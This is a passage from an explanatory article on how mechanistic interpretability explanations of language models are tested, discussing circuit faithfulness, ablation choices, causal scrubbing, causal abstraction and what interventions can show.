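A logit difference of 3.56 means "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John", and a difference of 3.10 means it is about 22 times as probable, so the circuit clearly picks the right name. But the intact model gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to words other than the two names, which the logit difference does not include.

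The circuit also wasn't running on its own, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer in place. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later layers left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore depend on components that the explanation doesn't cover.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues found another problem when they ablated all the name mover heads at once. They expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now copying the name, and the researchers called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers.

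A faithful circuit can therefore leave out a large part of what a model does. Suppose a model works out an answer in two separate ways, either of which is enough. A circuit that contained only one of them would reproduce the output perfectly. To catch such cases, Wang and colleagues added a second criterion, completeness: the circuit and the model should still match after the same components have gone from both. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit and $M$ the model, then for every set $K$ of components in the circuit, the quantity

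$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In the model with two ways of finding the answer, let $K$ be the one that the circuit contains. Without it, the circuit is empty and fails, while the model still answers correctly.

Nobody can test every set, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole groups of heads, and the mismatch was always small. They then searched for bad cases by adding heads to $K$ one at a time, choosing each to make the mismatch as large as possible. They found mismatches of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference. These sets mixed heads from different groups, and the researchers couldn't explain them. They acknowledge that the circuit fails this test, the hardest they applied.

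Their third criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to make a difference. Removing one name mover may change very little while the others still work. For each head, the researchers therefore looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing the head would then noticeably change the logit difference. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was low. Removing the least important head changed the logit difference by about 1% of its original value, or 0.04, which alters the ratio between the two names' probabilities by less than 4%.

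A comparison with a simpler circuit shows why the extra criteria are useful. The simpler circuit left out the backup name movers and the heads that work against the name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's differed by 0.46, so the simpler circuit looks better on faithfulness alone. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete, but the targeted search found equally large failures in both circuits.

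### Eleven neurons and the word "eat"

Some studies test a circuit for a single sentence, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active produce output at a given token. This restriction forces neurons to specialize and makes them easier to interpret.

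Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.983. The researchers ranked the neurons by their effect on this probability and added them to a circuit until it reached at least 95% of the original value without the rest. That took 11 neurons. They report ratios to the intact model's probability, and multiplying these by 0.983 gives the probabilities themselves:

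| Neurons set to zero | Ratio | Probability of "eat" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.983 |
| All except the 11 | 0.956 | 0.940 |
| Only the 11 | 0.198 | 0.195 |
| 11 random neurons | 0.998 | 0.981 |

The faithfulness score in the second row is a ratio of 0.956, which is close to 1, but the total probability of all words other than "eat" rises from 0.017 in the intact model to 0.060 in the circuit. Sampling from the intact model would produce a word other than "eat" about once in 59 tries, compared with about once in 17 for the circuit.

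We also learn little from the score of 0.956, because the researchers kept adding neurons until the ratio passed 0.95 on this sentence. Their finding is how few neurons this took. They repeated the procedure on 15 more sentences, and the median circuit needed 12 neurons. They didn't test whether the neurons chosen for one sentence would work on another sentence about a hungry character.

The third row tests whether the model needs these 11 neurons. Without them, the probability of "eat" falls to about a fifth of its original value, so they matter. Korznikov and colleagues call this ratio "completeness", but it is a much simpler test than Wang and colleagues' criterion of the same name.

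The random comparison in the last row adds little evidence. At most 40 of the model's 40,960 neurons are active at any token, so no more than about 1% are active anywhere in a ten-word prompt. Eleven neurons drawn at random are probably all inactive already, in which case setting them to zero changes nothing. A fairer comparison would use 11 random neurons that were active on this sentence.

For the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to give "mirror" 96% of its original probability. But when the researchers set those three neurons to zero, "mirror" still had a probability of 0.90, so the model has more than one route to this answer. A researcher who checked only faithfulness would find a small circuit that almost reproduces the original probability, but would not learn that the model can easily predict "mirror" without it.

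A circuit can also give a token a higher probability than the intact model does. After "The cat saw a mouse and started to", the intact model gives "chase" 0.815, while a circuit of 20 neurons gives it 0.91. The neurons outside the circuit must normally lower the probability, so an explanation of why the model gives "chase" 0.815 would have to include them. All these circuits ran with every attention head in place, the reverse of Wang and colleagues' choice.

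### How the score changes with the ablation

The same circuit can be tested on the same task in many ways. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices, including what to ablate, what to replace it with, and at which token positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. They then repeated the test of the indirect-object circuit with different settings.

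Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads, or nodes, which changes the input to every later component. Ablating an edge is more precise because it changes only what one component receives from another. The indirect-object hypothesis specifies which heads feed which, so Miller and colleagues consider edges at specified token positions the best representation of it. With those settings, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the whole model does. This suggests that something outside the circuit normally narrows the gap.

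Other changes also affected the scores. Resampling, which replaces activations with those from a single other sentence, gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for edges. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. Using more sentences to compute the averages raised them. Scores were also higher for sentences beginning "When John and Mary" than for those beginning "When Mary and John".

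A circuit's score also depends on whether one averages across sentences before or after dividing its logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 5 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 4 and 1.5. Both average 2.75, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 80% and 300%, which average 190%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the per-sentence percentages instead produced substantially higher scores for the same circuit.

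Some of this sensitivity reflects real differences in what the settings test. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a hand-written program, so its true circuit was known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An attention head needs each token's position to compute this. Positions are the same in every text, so resampling leaves this information intact, and the connection that supplies it seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information, which makes the same connection essential.

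An earlier study had counted that connection as part of the true circuit and concluded that three automatic search methods, all of which used resampling, failed to recover the circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues left out the connections that resampling doesn't need and had the methods ablate edges, all three found the true circuit exactly. Similarly, a researcher needs zero ablation to study how GPT-2 predicts that a name should come next, but mean ablation to study how it predicts which of two names it should be.

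This defence doesn't cover the order of averaging or the number of sentences used for each average. A hypothesis about indirect objects implies nothing about either, so a score that depends on them partly reflects the procedure. Readers need to know these settings to interpret a figure such as "87% faithful".

Common settings would at least make results comparable. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built MIB, a benchmark that compares methods for finding circuits on the same models and tasks. One score rewards a circuit for high performance, and another rewards it for matching the model, so performing better than the model counts as an error. But most trained language models have no known mechanism to compare with, so the top-ranked method is only the one whose circuits are most faithful under MIB's settings.

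### Sentences on which the circuit fails

Miller and colleagues also looked at the scores for individual sentences. For the indirect-object circuit, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores that large can arise when the intact model barely distinguishes the two names, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. The wide spread among ordinary sentences is more worrying, since it shows that the circuit matches the model on average partly because overshoots on some sentences offset shortfalls on others.

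In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the inputs on which the outputs of published circuits differed most from the whole model's. The indirect-object circuit matched the model poorly on some ordinary sentences from its own task, as did a circuit for docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside Python functions.

A circuit's failures on individual sentences matter more for an explanation than for an engineering approximation. If the circuit is how the model chooses the name, there should be a reason it works for "Mary and John went to the store" and not for a similar sentence about a school. Perhaps another mechanism contributes to the output on some sentences, or the ablation disturbs some more than others. The average faithfulness score can't distinguish these possibilities.

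### Comparison with random circuits

A circuit might reproduce the model's answer on 95% of prompts, but how impressive that is depends on how well other circuits of the same size would do. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* makes this comparison for 14 tasks. Four of them have published circuits in pretrained models: indirect objects, docstrings, acronyms, and "greater-than", in which GPT-2 must complete a range of years with a year later than the first. The other ten come from InterpBench, a set of small transformers that Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built to have known mechanisms.

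For each task, the researchers took the published or known circuit, replaced some of its parts with random parts from elsewhere in the model, and ran the result with resampling. Each score below is the percentage of new prompts on which the circuit gave the intact model's answer or, for the greater-than task, any later year.

| Task | Original circuit | 20% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
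| Indirect objects | 99.0 | 66.2 | 47.7 |
| Greater-than | 99.7 | 78.5 | 53.7 |
| Docstrings | 34.0 | 23.8 | 10.9 |
| InterpBench task 111 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 90.2 |

With three-quarters of its connections replaced, the indirect-object circuit does about as well as guessing at random between the two names. Replacing the same share of connections hardly lowers the score on InterpBench task 111. A circuit's score of 95% would therefore be good evidence on the indirect-object task but weak evidence on task 111. On a scale where the heavily altered circuit scores 0 and the original scores 1, 95% becomes 0.92 for indirect objects but only 0.67 for task 111.

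The published docstring circuit gives the model's answer on only a third of prompts. Its discoverers had tested it differently, by running the model on an altered prompt and copying in the circuit's activations from the original prompt. Miller and colleagues point out that this method lets information from the original prompt travel through connections that aren't in the circuit, which may explain part of the difference in results.

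Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned requirements like Wang and colleagues' into statistical tests. A circuit should preserve the model's performance, removing it should destroy that performance, and it should have no superfluous parts. Less strict versions of the tests require only that the circuit do better than randomly drawn ones. Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. The circuits built into a model by design met the requirements, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

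But a circuit can outperform random ones without being very specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. On each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked a model's components by estimated effect and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the components kept on at least half the examples.

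They did this twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the components and once with individual MLP neurons. They also used two ranking methods, and the results below are from EAP-IG. The circuits of heads and layers were consistent, typically covering 89% of the components that mattered on any one example. For most tasks, ablating such a circuit also lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and layers.

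Li and Subramani then ablated each task's circuit and tested the model on the other tasks. On average, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. So the components matter, but they matter for tasks as different as addition and science questions. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers.

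The Gemma models show how this can happen. They have few of the smaller units, and MLP layers made up more than 90% of their circuits. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP layers, and the top 10% of its components is about 23 components, so ablating almost any task's circuit removes most of the model's MLP layers. It would be surprising if any ability survived that. The ablation also leaves very few MLP layers from which to draw a random set for comparison.

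Neuron circuits had the opposite problem. They were specific, since ablating a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29 points more than ablating another task's, but they typically covered only 4% of the neurons that mattered on a single example. On the indirect-object task, however, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. That makes sense if the model performs this task mainly with attention heads, as Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2.

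### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so it matters whether the better circuit gets the higher score. The main experiment in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tested this with pairs of circuits of equal size. Each circuit received two scores:

- Its faithfulness was the KL divergence between the intact model's output and the circuit's, on 100 prompts. The researchers measured it separately with resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation.
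- Its behavioural score was the percentage of answers that matched the intact model's on 100 other prompts, always with resampling. Each prompt was run with replacement activations from three different prompts. For greater-than, any later year counted as a match.

The researchers call a pair of circuits "misranked" if the one with the better behavioural score is less faithful. They first compared the randomly altered circuits with one another. With resampling, they found misranked pairs in all 14 tasks, at rates between 0.7% and 16.3%. Switching to zero ablation raised the rate for the greater-than task from 4.4% to 53.4%, so choosing the more faithful circuit was worse than choosing at random.

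They then compared circuits that automatic search methods had found. Two of the methods, EAP and EAP-IG, estimate the effect of each connection from gradients. ACDC removes connections one by one and keeps those that matter, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep by training. The researchers ran each method 30 times per task on different prompts. In the four tasks with pretrained models, the percentages of misranked pairs were:

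| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

Using the logit difference or probability difference instead of KL divergence gave similar rates overall. The proposed cause is context distortion, since the replacement signals happen to disrupt some circuits less than others.

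To test this, the researchers selected 100 pairs from the search results that were misranked on both sets of prompts and whose behavioural scores differed by at least half a percentage point. They then restored some of the intact model's signals on connections outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. They restored the inputs to 80% of the affected components, then 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%, with ten random selections at each level. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring 5% was enough, which typically meant the inputs to a single component.

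### Is it the score that is wrong?

These results depend on what counts as the better circuit. The behavioural score also comes from an ablated model, so it doesn't measure the circuit in its normal surroundings, and it is based only on the top answer. With resampling, both scores use the same kind of ablation, so a pair of circuits may be misranked only because KL divergence differs from top-answer agreement, or because the two scores use different sets of prompts.

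The sizes of the differences support this reading. Among the 959 misranked pairs of discovered circuits in pretrained models with resampling, the median difference in behavioural score was 0.67 percentage points. For most tasks, that is two answers out of 300, a difference that testing another 100 prompts could easily have reversed. Only 36 of the pairs differed by five points or more. The rates of 13.2% to 24.4% are therefore good evidence that faithfulness can't distinguish circuits of nearly equal quality, but weak evidence that it often leads researchers to choose a much worse circuit.

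With zero ablation, the two scores differ in both the ablation and the measure. Miller and colleagues had already shown that a circuit's score changes with the ablation, so a change in rankings is unsurprising. Calling the zero-ablation ranking wrong assumes that resampling gives the right one. Measuring behaviour with zero ablation instead would probably have lowered the misranking rates for zero ablation and raised those for resampling.

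The InterpBench models provide stronger evidence because their mechanisms are known. On task 93, the known circuit gave the model's answer 99.9% of the time with resampling. With zero ablation, 129 of 180 randomly altered circuits had better faithfulness scores than the known one, although they matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. The faithfulness score with zero ablation is therefore a bad standard, whatever one thinks of the behavioural score, because it ranks randomly altered circuits above the true mechanism. With resampling, only 2 of the 180 scored better than the known circuit, by less than a tenth of a point.

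The 96 corrected rankings show that signals from outside a circuit can change which of two circuits looks more faithful, but they are harder to interpret because each pair got up to 50 attempts and needed only one success. If a random change to the signals had even a one-in-ten chance of reversing a ranking, 50 independent attempts would almost always include a success. Checking each success on the second set of prompts makes it less likely that the success was due to chance in the first set, but it doesn't rule out rankings that almost any change would reverse.

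The researchers say they ran no matched random controls. One such control would restore the same number of signals in pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly. If that reversed the correct rankings just as often, the experiment would show only that the rankings are fragile. If it rarely reversed them, the case that the missing signals caused the original mistakes would be much stronger.

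## Does the explanation predict what happens when the internals are changed?

A circuit can pass every faithfulness test even if nobody knows what algorithm it runs. Interchange interventions are a harder test, because a proposed algorithm has to predict their results.

Suppose a network adds three numbers from 1 to 10. Any correct method of addition predicts its output on all 1,000 possible inputs. But an interchange intervention copies an internal value from the network's run on one input into its run on a second, which gives a million pairs of inputs to test. If the copied value is the sum of the first two numbers, the predicted output is the wrong answer for the second input in 93% of the pairs. The claim that the network is good at addition can't predict those wrong answers.

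### Matching an algorithm to a network

As in Pîslar and colleagues' study, the network might start with either the first two numbers or the last two. Take 2, 3 and 4 as the original input, which add up to 9, and 5, 2 and 1 as the second input, which add up to 8. The researcher copies an activation from the second run into the original one:

| Content of the copied activation | Output in the original run |
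|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers, 7 | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| The sum of the last two numbers, 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| The finished answer, 8 | 8 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

Some pairs of inputs cannot distinguish the two orders of addition. For example, if the second input is 5, 1 and 7, both orders predict an output of 10. The two predictions agree on 6.7% of the million pairs, so a network that used one order would match the other order's prediction that often by coincidence.

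In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) developed a general theory of such comparisons that defines when an algorithm is an accurate simplification of a network.

An alignment assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons, along with a function that translates the activations of those neurons into a value of the variable. The groups can't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none of them. The algorithm is an accurate abstraction if matched interventions always have matching results:

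$$\tau(\text{network after intervention } i) = \text{algorithm after intervention } \omega(i)$$

$\tau$ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and $\omega(i)$ is the change to the algorithm that corresponds to the change $i$ in the network. In the example, $i$ sets the neurons for the first sum to their activations from the second run, and $\omega(i)$ sets that sum to 7. The two sides must then have the same output, 11, and the same value for every intermediate variable.

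Real networks rarely store a variable in dedicated neurons. For example, if $S$ is the sum of the first two numbers and $z$ is the third, one neuron might hold $S + 3z$ and another $S - z$. The output is the average of the two neurons.

| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input: 2, 3, 4 | 17 | 1 | 9 |
| Second input: 5, 2, 1 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Original, with neuron 1 copied | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
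| Original, with neuron 2 copied | 17 | 6 | 11.5 |
| Original, with $S$ copied | 19 | 3 | 11 |

Copying either neuron gives an output that isn't a whole number, so a researcher who tried only single neurons would conclude that the network doesn't store $S$. For the last row, the researcher converts the two activations into $S = (n_1 + 3n_2)/4$ and $z = (n_1 - n_2)/4$, changes $S$ from 5 to 7, leaves $z$ at 4, and converts back. Geiger and colleagues extended the earlier theory to cover such cases by allowing a reversible change of coordinates before the intervention.

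### Swaps that should change nothing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) takes the opposite approach. Redwood, an AI safety organization, makes only those swaps that should leave the model's performance unchanged if the hypothesis is true. For the hypothesis that a network adds the first two numbers and then the third, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Choose an input at random, such as 2, 3 and 4, and note the right answer, 9.
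2. Start at the output and work backwards. The hypothesis implies that the output depends only on the first sum, 5, and the third number, 4. Take the activation for the first sum from a random input with the same sum, such as 1, 4 and 9. Take the activation for the third number from another input that ends in 4.
3. Do the same one step further back. The part of the network that computes the first sum now gets its first number from any input that starts with 1, and its second from any input with a 4 in the middle.
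4. Wherever the hypothesis treats a connection as unimportant, use an activation from a completely random input.
5. Compute the output from this patchwork, measure the loss, and repeat many times.

The share of performance recovered is the average loss, rescaled so that shuffled labels score 0% and the intact model scores 100%.

The swaps are much more thorough than replacing one component at a time. In Redwood's study of a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced, a single run could combine activations from up to 51 inputs.

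A sequence of brackets is balanced if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones and never closes a bracket that isn't open. Redwood hypothesized that two attention heads check the count and whether the sequence starts with an opening bracket, while a third checks the nesting. More specific versions of the hypothesis also described where these heads get their information:

| What the hypothesis specifies | Performance recovered |
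|---|---|
| The three heads, and how two of them check the count | 88% |
| The three heads, and how the third checks the nesting | 84% |
| All of the above | 72% |

The baseline inflates these scores, so a score of 72% doesn't mean that Redwood explained 72% of what the model does. The loss with shuffled labels is 4.30, because the model is confident and each confident wrong answer adds a lot to the loss. Only 26% of the sequences are balanced, so a rule that ignored the brackets and always gave "balanced" a probability of 0.26 would have a loss of about 0.57. That rule would score 87%, well above the most specific hypothesis. The scrubbed model may still tell most balanced sequences from unbalanced ones, because a few confident mistakes can produce most of the loss.

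The second test was about induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in the text predicts "B" when "A" appears again. A common account says that the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In a two-layer model without MLP layers, this account recovered only 35% of performance. Redwood then let the hypothesis use more information, for example by allowing the attention head to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. Several changes of this kind raised the recovered performance to 86%.

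Some of that gain may be automatic, because a hypothesis that lets information through more paths permits fewer swaps. The hypothesis that the whole model computes the output permits no swaps inside the model, so it always recovers 100%, much like Pîslar and colleagues' trivial algorithm. The simple account's low score is better evidence, because it shows that induction heads in this model depend on more than the usual description includes.

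### When errors cancel

A false hypothesis can also get a perfect score. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, built small computations with known mechanisms to find out when this happens. One takes a list of numbers that ends in 1 or −1, adds them all up, and mistakenly adds 2 to the result. The false hypothesis is that it ignores the last number. Scrubbing therefore replaces that number at random:

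| Last number | Replaced by | Output minus right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |

The four cases are equally common, so the average error is 2. The unaltered computation has the same average error, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of performance. Scheurer and colleagues expect such cancellation mainly when a model performs poorly, because swaps can then improve some answers while making others worse. They recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs. Comparing the scrubbed output with the model's own output, instead of with the right answer, would also expose the mistake, since the two outputs differ by 2 in half the cases.

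Their other tests were more encouraging. They scrubbed all 24 hypotheses about the order in which a computation adds four digits. Hypotheses equivalent to the true order had almost no loss, and the loss grew with the number of wrong steps. But scrubbing can't distinguish algorithms inside a single step. If the hypothesis is only that one part of a network sorts a list, any sorting algorithm will pass.

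One comment on their post describes scrubbing as a way to derive an especially aggressive prediction from a hypothesis. False hypotheses sometimes make true predictions, so passing the test is only moderate evidence. A bad failure seems to be stronger evidence that a precisely stated hypothesis is false. In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) found that each of the three methods they compared accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

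Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. He suggests that other researchers had little incentive to use a test that makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied by pointing to successes on small models, including the explanation of modular addition, which had held up well in his own version of the test.

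### Testing every step

Scrubbing and interchange interventions usually measure only the final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, require the intermediate steps to match as well. They divide the network and its explanation into the same number of steps and use two translations between them. One turns activations into the symbols that the explanation uses, such as "clause 3 contains $x_1$", and the other turns symbols back into activations. The explanation must then satisfy four axioms:

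| Axiom | What the researcher runs | What it must match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The explanation, from the input up to some step | The network's translated activations at that point |
| Component equivalence | One step of the explanation, starting from the network's translated activations | The network's translated activations after that step |
| Prefix replaceability | The explanation up to some step, then the rest of the network | The network's normal output |
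| Component replaceability | The network, with one step replaced by the explanation's version | The network's normal output |

Each axiom allows some error, measured as the share of inputs on which the match fails. The prefix axioms are needed because errors can build up across steps. If each of ten steps independently went wrong on 5% of inputs, each step would look good on its own, but about 40% of inputs would have an error in at least one step.

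Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT, a logic problem. The model gets a formula made of ten clauses such as "$x_0$ or not $x_2$" and has to determine whether any way of setting five variables to true or false satisfies every clause. It was right 99.76% of the time. They propose that the first layer parses the text into clauses and the second tests possible settings. The five variables have 32 possible settings, and 34 neurons in the second layer each respond to formulas that particular settings satisfy. If any of these neurons is active, the model classifies the formula as satisfiable.

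They described the 34 neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists the settings that activate each neuron. The more complex one uses decision trees, so it can also include settings that make a neuron less active. The error rates below are upper limits of 95% confidence intervals:

| Step of the explanation | Intermediate state wrong | Final output changed |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing into clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
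| Neurons, simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simple lists are clearly worse at predicting which neurons are active, but substituting them for the real computation changes fewer answers. A researcher who checked only the output would therefore pick the less accurate description of the network's internals. The rates of 30.9% and 18.2% are not as bad as they look, because a single wrong neuron out of 34 makes the whole state count as wrong.

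A replaceability score also depends on how the researchers choose to translate symbols back into activations. Palumbo and colleagues gave every active neuron a value of 2, although any value above 0.5 counted as active. Without this amplification, replacing the neurons with the simple lists changed 13.5% of answers, and replacing them with the decision trees changed 24.9%.

The same problem is worse for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues' explanation uses sines and cosines, while the axioms require symbols that are either equal or different. Palumbo and colleagues treated two intermediate states as equal if they had the same effects on everything that followed. By that standard, the explanation matched the network on every test input. When they instead rounded the intermediate values to one decimal place, the error rate for the second step was 100%.

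They conclude that the explanation satisfies the axioms but doesn't fully capture the model's behaviour. The second finding deserves more weight. If two states count as equal whenever they have the same effects, checking the intermediate state adds little to checking the output, although the equivalence axioms were meant to improve on output checks alone. The axioms also compare only the model's top answer (or its top few), so an explanation could satisfy all four and still get the probabilities wrong.

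### If the translation can be anything

When a network mixes its variables together, researchers usually train the translation. They write down an algorithm, run interchange interventions, and adjust the translation so that the network gives the answers the algorithm predicts. They then measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of held-out interventions where the network's most probable answer matches the algorithm's. Most researchers allow only linear translations, like the one for the two neurons above, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

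Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such limit, any algorithm that gives the right answers can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, so the test can't distinguish between these algorithms. The proof assumes fairly mild conditions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output.

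The three-number example shows roughly why. Suppose a network really adds the first two numbers first, but keeps enough information at each layer to identify its input. An unrestricted translation can map the activations for 2, 3 and 4 to "the last two numbers add up to 7". If a researcher then changes this 7 to a 3, the translation can return any activations that make the network output 5. The network then appears to add the last two numbers first, when in fact the translation computed the new answer.

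This proof shows only that a suitable translation exists. To test whether training would find one, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as translations. In one experiment, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to determine whether the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear translations, the accuracy for the expected algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored the results of the two comparisons. With nonlinear translations, the accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

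The next experiment used the indirect-object task and Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB, as in "A and B… A gave to", or ABBA. A nonlinear translation reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. This accuracy cannot show that the untrained models identify indirect objects by checking the order of the names, because their weights are random.

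A perfect score with a flexible translation is therefore evidence for an algorithm only if the same procedure fails on a network that can't be using that algorithm. An untrained copy of the model is an easy control. However, the experiments don't show that every algorithm can be matched in practice. For one algorithm in the object-comparison task, even nonlinear translations stayed near 50%, about what guessing would give. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a translation network that was too small.

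### Limits on the translation

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear translations. On the largest Pythia model, the linear translation's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training, as it should in a test of the model's own mechanism. But the linear translation sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so it may have learned some of the task too.

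A linear translation is justified only if models store their variables linearly, and researchers disagree about whether they do. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that neural networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* mentions examples in small networks, such as one trained to repeat sequences of symbols, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. These findings are compatible, since a researcher may be able to read a concept from a model's activations even if the model never uses it. Linear translations are therefore a reasonable default for language models for now, though they would miss any nonlinear variables.

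Testing the translation on new kinds of input is a better safeguard. The nonlinear translations worked on held-out sentences, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on a completely different set. An algorithm that depends only on the order of the names should work for any names, so the translation had apparently learned something about the particular names. The ordinary held-out sentences didn't reveal this because they used the same names as the training sentences.

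Researchers can also avoid training a translation. In the entity-binding study, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the entire activation of one token at one layer, so this objection doesn't apply to their interventions. But copying a whole activation can't separate variables that the model stores in it. When a trained translation is necessary, Sutter and colleagues suggest examining the trade-off between its accuracy and its complexity. They have no principled rule for deciding how much complexity is too much, and the same question remained unsettled after an earlier debate about tools for reading information from activations.

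### What an intervention is evidence for

Even an intervention with no translation supports a narrower claim than researchers often make from it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply a distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl between three kinds of causal question. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
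|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, and it will work on new attacks |
| For one harmful answer, a particular change would have led to refusal | The change would have worked in this case | It would work on other inputs |

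Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the reported experiments justified. For example, papers used words like "encodes" to describe the results of interventions, or referred to "the circuit" when the experiments had shown only that one circuit affects the output. This estimate comes from a pilot study and depends on assigning a causal meaning to common verbs. Some researchers probably meant those verbs loosely, and Joshi and colleagues say the result reflects immature terminology more than unreliable findings.

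They also argue that claims about what would have happened in a single case remain largely unverifiable. This is less of a problem for language models than for patients in a drug trial, because a researcher can rerun the model on the same prompt and change only one activation. But it is hard to decide which change answers the question. For example, whether a model would still have answered "Ann" without the stored clause number may depend on the type of ablation.

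## Does the explanation predict the model's mistakes?

Interchange interventions can distinguish between algorithms that all give the right answers, because the interventions make the model give wrong ones. Researchers can also study the mistakes a model makes while running normally, which an intervention can't have caused. These mistakes can help distinguish between the algorithms too, because two algorithms that give the same answers when they work will usually fail on different problems.

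In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained small transformers on a calculation with two loops. It starts from an odd number *n*. The first loop replaces *n* with (3*n* + 1)/2 until the result is even, and the second halves that result until it is odd. Starting from 53, the first loop runs once and gives 80. The second runs four times, giving 40, 20, 10 and 5.

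Each number base from 2 to 57 had its own model. The base-27 model was right 71% of the time, and about three-quarters of its wrong answers were the right answer multiplied by 2, 4 or another power of two. A program that halves too few times makes this mistake. The model did the arithmetic correctly but got the length of the halving loop wrong. For numbers that go through the first loop once, it had learned to halve at most three times, so it should answer 10 for 53.

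A few rules of this kind accounted for over 99% of the models' answers when the first loop was short enough for them to have learned it, and for 85% to 95% of their other answers. Charton and Narayanan found the rules without looking inside the models, and they can't explain how the odd-base models compute the loop lengths, which depend on the number's last binary digits.

### Guessing the carry

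A model that adds two numbers without showing its working writes the answer from left to right, but carries move from right to left. To get the first digit of 147 + 255 right, it must account for carries from columns it hasn't written yet. The units add up to 12, which raises the tens from 9 to 10 and the hundreds from 3 to 4, so the answer is 402. Missing the carry from the units would give 392, and missing only the carry from the tens would give 302.

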